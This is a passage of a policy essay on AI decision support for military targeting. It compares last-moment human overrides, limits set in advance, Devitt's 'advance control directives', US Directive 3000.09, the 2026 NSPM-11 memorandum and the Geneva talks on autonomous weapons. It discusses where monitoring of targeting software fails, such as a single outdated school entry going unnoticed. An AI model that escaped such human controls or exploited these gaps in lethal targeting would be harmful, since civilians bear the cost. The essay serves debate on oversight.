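Johnson also wants designers to build ethical considerations into decision support systems. His framework combines virtue ethics, including learning from admirable people, with duties that limit what anyone may do and with reasoning about consequences. These conflict in the cases where an officer most needs help. For example, a strike that would probably save more civilians than it killed might still seem to a decent commander like a betrayal of people she had promised to protect. Designers who settle such conflicts in the software make the moral judgment themselves. The software could instead point out the conflict and leave the judgment to the officer, but she would then need the time and evidence that the other measures provide.

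### The case against last-moment overrides

Santoro, in his essay for the Modern War Institute, thinks this effort is misdirected. A human can often correct a traffic-management algorithm because mistakes are visible and there is time to reverse them, but in combat people are hurried and a mistake may be irreversible. He concludes that last-minute human intervention is least reliable in the situations where people most want it.

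Santoro would have people exercise judgment mainly when they design a system and set its limits. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as unusual outputs or a change in the pattern of attacks, and step in when they saw them. Armed forces already distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and he would extend these distinctions to the engineers who build targeting systems and the officials who buy them.

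This kind of monitoring would catch a model that suddenly nominated twice as many houses. It would be much less likely to catch one school on an outdated list. A single wrong entry among a thousand wouldn't change the overall pattern, so someone would have to look at that entry to find the mistake.

### Extending the will and offloading it

The philosopher Wood (2026), writing in *Ethics and Information Technology*, makes a more ambitious case for judgment in advance. He argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control with no human watching it, while a decision support system may not be, even if a human approves every strike.

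Wood's basic example is an office thermostat. He sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it adjusts the heating without further input from him. It extends his will by carrying out his decision. It does not respond to moral reasons, so it will not turn up the heat if a colleague who becomes ill in the cold is coming to a meeting. Wood thinks he still controls it, and that the failure is his for not having thought of the colleague. He therefore rejects the tracking condition, which requires the system itself to respond to the relevant moral reasons.

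He applies the same idea to an autonomous weapon that finds tanks by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this has several ways to limit what it may hit:

- She can choose hardware that cannot do certain things. A weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away.
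- She can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be.
- She can require several sensors to agree before it fires, raise the confidence threshold, or load a list of markings it must never attack.

If she then sends it to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, Wood regards each vehicle it hits as a target she chose. In terms he takes from Sean Welsh, humans are outside the "firing loop" but inside the "policy loop", where they set the rules the weapon follows. His conditions are that the user understands the weapon well enough to foresee its effects, acts in good faith, and does not use a weapon that keeps learning in the field.

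Decision support systems are Wood's main example of technology that leads people to offload their will. The machine's recommendation comes first, so it frames the human's thinking. People may also trust the machine more than themselves. When someone simply defers, Wood writes, she "stops acting as an agent", even though her choices may have grave moral consequences. He accepts that design and training can prevent this, so not every such system has this effect.

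Wood argues that using decision support differs in kind from using an autonomous weapon. The two seem alike when a commander sets the parameters of a nominating system and tells her staff to act on its output. But the user of an autonomous weapon, he says, has to think through the whole engagement before she releases it, whereas decision support brings humans in only after the machine has produced its answer.

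But this compares careful use of one technology with careless use of the other. A hurried commander could release a weapon with its factory settings, in a grid square that another program recommended. A careful one could restrict a system that nominates targets to launchers in open country, and check each nomination against fresh video. How a person uses a system mainly determines whether it extends or replaces her will.

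Wood's idea of control is also less demanding than it first appears. He says that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of her weapon but exercises it with gross negligence. Likewise, the thermostat's owner was in control even though his colleague fell ill. On this view, we can use control to decide whom to blame for a death, but it does not show that anyone considered the people at risk.

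### Directives signed beforehand

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders put such limits in writing by signing an "advance control directive" for a machine that will act too fast, too slowly or too far away for anyone to supervise it properly. She borrows the idea from medicine, where patients can sign advance care directives about the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

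Before signing the directive, the commander works through possible situations with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. The simulation slows down a fast system, such as a cyber defence, and speeds up a slow one, such as an underwater drone crossing an empty ocean, so that people can follow what it does. The directive describes the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it is suited to, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for each function, and what records the machine must keep. It must also cover failures to act, for example by stating whether an autonomous vessel should give away its position to help people on a stranded boat. The commander who signs must know the system intimately. Devitt suggests that more senior commanders might need only a summary of the main decisions but should accept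 ultimate responsibility.

Medical directives carry more weight when the patient was well informed and had repeated conversations with experts. Devitt concludes that a commander who received only some of the relevant facts is not fully responsible for what she signs. For example, if the officials who bought the targeting software had hidden its trouble with apartment houses, her signature would be weak evidence of what she had agreed to.

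Devitt concedes that medical directives have a poor record, citing a large body of evidence that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because illnesses change quickly and no conversation can cover every complication. She answers that people can limit a machine more tightly than an illness, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. This deals with only part of the problem, because much of the difficulty in medicine comes from unforeseen events, and an enemy trying to surprise you will cause more of those than most diseases do.

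### What general limits miss

The main objection to deciding in advance is that general rules will not fit every case. Aristotle observed this about laws, and concluded that someone has to correct the law where it goes wrong. For example, a rule forbidding strikes within 200 metres of a school will not protect the children if their teacher has moved the class to a bakery's cellar.

Devitt herself cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan in phases nearly led to disaster for the British. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe the same concern about autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Users make their legal assessment before they activate the weapon, and that assessment may be out of date by the time the weapon fires, especially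 if the weapon operates for a long time or where conditions change.

Short time limits help, as does requiring the machine to stop and request instructions when it encounters something unexpected. But this requirement only works if the machine can detect that the situation is unexpected. It can easily detect that it has left its grid square, but it is less likely to detect that the people around a truck are mourners.

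Armies can reduce the problem by setting advance limits on what officers may approve without requiring them to approve anything. An officer may then spare the bakery even if the rules allow a strike, but she may not hit a forbidden building on a strong hunch. This protects civilians from gaps in the rules and from her worst guesses. However, a launcher about to fire from a forbidden area may escape while she looks for someone who can authorize an exception.

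### Both answers applied to the officer

Suppose, with invented figures, that the software nominates 700 vehicles in open country and 300 buildings in the town. Her commander has ordered that nobody may approve a building without a picture from the past 24 hours. Ordinary code can enforce this by checking the date on each picture, and it holds back 100 buildings until someone gets a recent picture. The cell spends a minute on each vehicle and ten minutes on each of the other 200 buildings. That takes 20 people about two and a quarter hours, compared with more than eight hours if they spent ten minutes on everything.

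The commander's rule has to block approval rather than only issue an alert. The Pentagon's platform reportedly issued alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike, and officials went ahead anyway. For the reason Wood gives, the one-minute check on vehicles also depends on an earlier judgment that the area has few tractors. If that judgment is wrong, the cell will make mistakes quickly.

The officer now has ten minutes, a recent picture of the suspected command post, and perhaps a patrol she can call. She meets the knowledge and control conditions much better than she did when she had two minutes and a score. But if no source could reveal the family in the basement, the extra time will not help her find them. A rule against firing rockets at any building where people might live would save the family even though nobody knows they are there. It would also let some real command posts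 survive, and an enemy who learned of the rule would have a reason to put more of them in apartment buildings.

If such a rule saves the family, the credit belongs to the commander who made it, and the officer may have had nothing to decide. Moving judgment earlier can therefore leave the decision with a human other than the officer. This is acceptable as long as the army also moves the responsibility to that person and does not tell the officer afterwards that every strike was her own choice.

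### What the rules require now

Blanchard and Bruun's comparison helps sort out which rules apply to her software. An autonomous weapon carries out a decision that people made beforehand in general terms, while a decision support system informs a decision that a person still has to make. The support system's mistakes therefore cause harm only if someone acts on them. Both can weaken human judgment, but most of the international debate has been about autonomous weapons.

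In the United States, the main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Designers of weapons with autonomous functions must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but the directive does not require a human in the loop for every attack. Santoro thinks the armed forces have nevertheless treated the directive as a reason to rely on last-moment overrides. The directive also requires limits set in advance, under which a weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise break off or request the operator's input.

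None of this clearly applies to the officer's software. Nichols (2026) points out in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. A program that only nominates buildings has no weapon of its own, so it appears to fall outside the directive, even when a human approves its nominations every few seconds. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

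The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The memorandum does not specify whether the requirement for human judgment should stay. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) suggests that the update could bring a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

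Other parts of the memorandum do cover decision support, because they apply to all AI that national security agencies adopt. They require the AI to be reliable and controllable, and staff to be trained in what it can and cannot do. But the memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a headquarters could meet that definition with software whose individual nominations no officer can check.

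In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. This was also a limit set in advance, though by a company instead of a commander. It did not cover decision support. On 27 February, the government ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic's models. The campaign against Iran began the next day, and Claude reportedly still suggested targets through Maven. The company and the Pentagon then went to court. According to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, under the June memorandum, agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use, and many people read this clause as a response to the dispute.

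The government reasonably argues that private suppliers should leave the limits on weapons to commanders who answer to elected leaders. If they do, commanders have a duty to set limits of their own.

Governments have long discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva, and in November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules on them. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. Wood quotes a 2025 draft from the talks that includes the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The draft would require the effects of these weapons to be predictable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using them.

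The Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons, so they do not by themselves cover a system that leaves the attack to a human. Blanchard and Bruun doubt that the two kinds of system are always distinct. Patriot can wait for an operator to approve a shot or fire by itself, depending on its mode. Decision support can also become an autonomous weapon in practice if the operator approves whatever it recommends. If rules apply only when no human approves the attack, armies could easily avoid them by having someone like Marek approve it.

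Blanchard and Bruun think governments could add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks about it, or take no special approach. They think the similarities and differences between the two kinds of system could justify any of these options, and they recommend that governments consider whether separate talks are needed.

Existing law might require a legal review of the officer's software before it is used. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. Blanchard and Bruun report that it is unclear whether this includes decision-support software. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that it does when the software is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons. On that reading, lawyers in those states would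 have to examine a program that recommends buildings for rocket strikes before any officer reviewed its recommendations.
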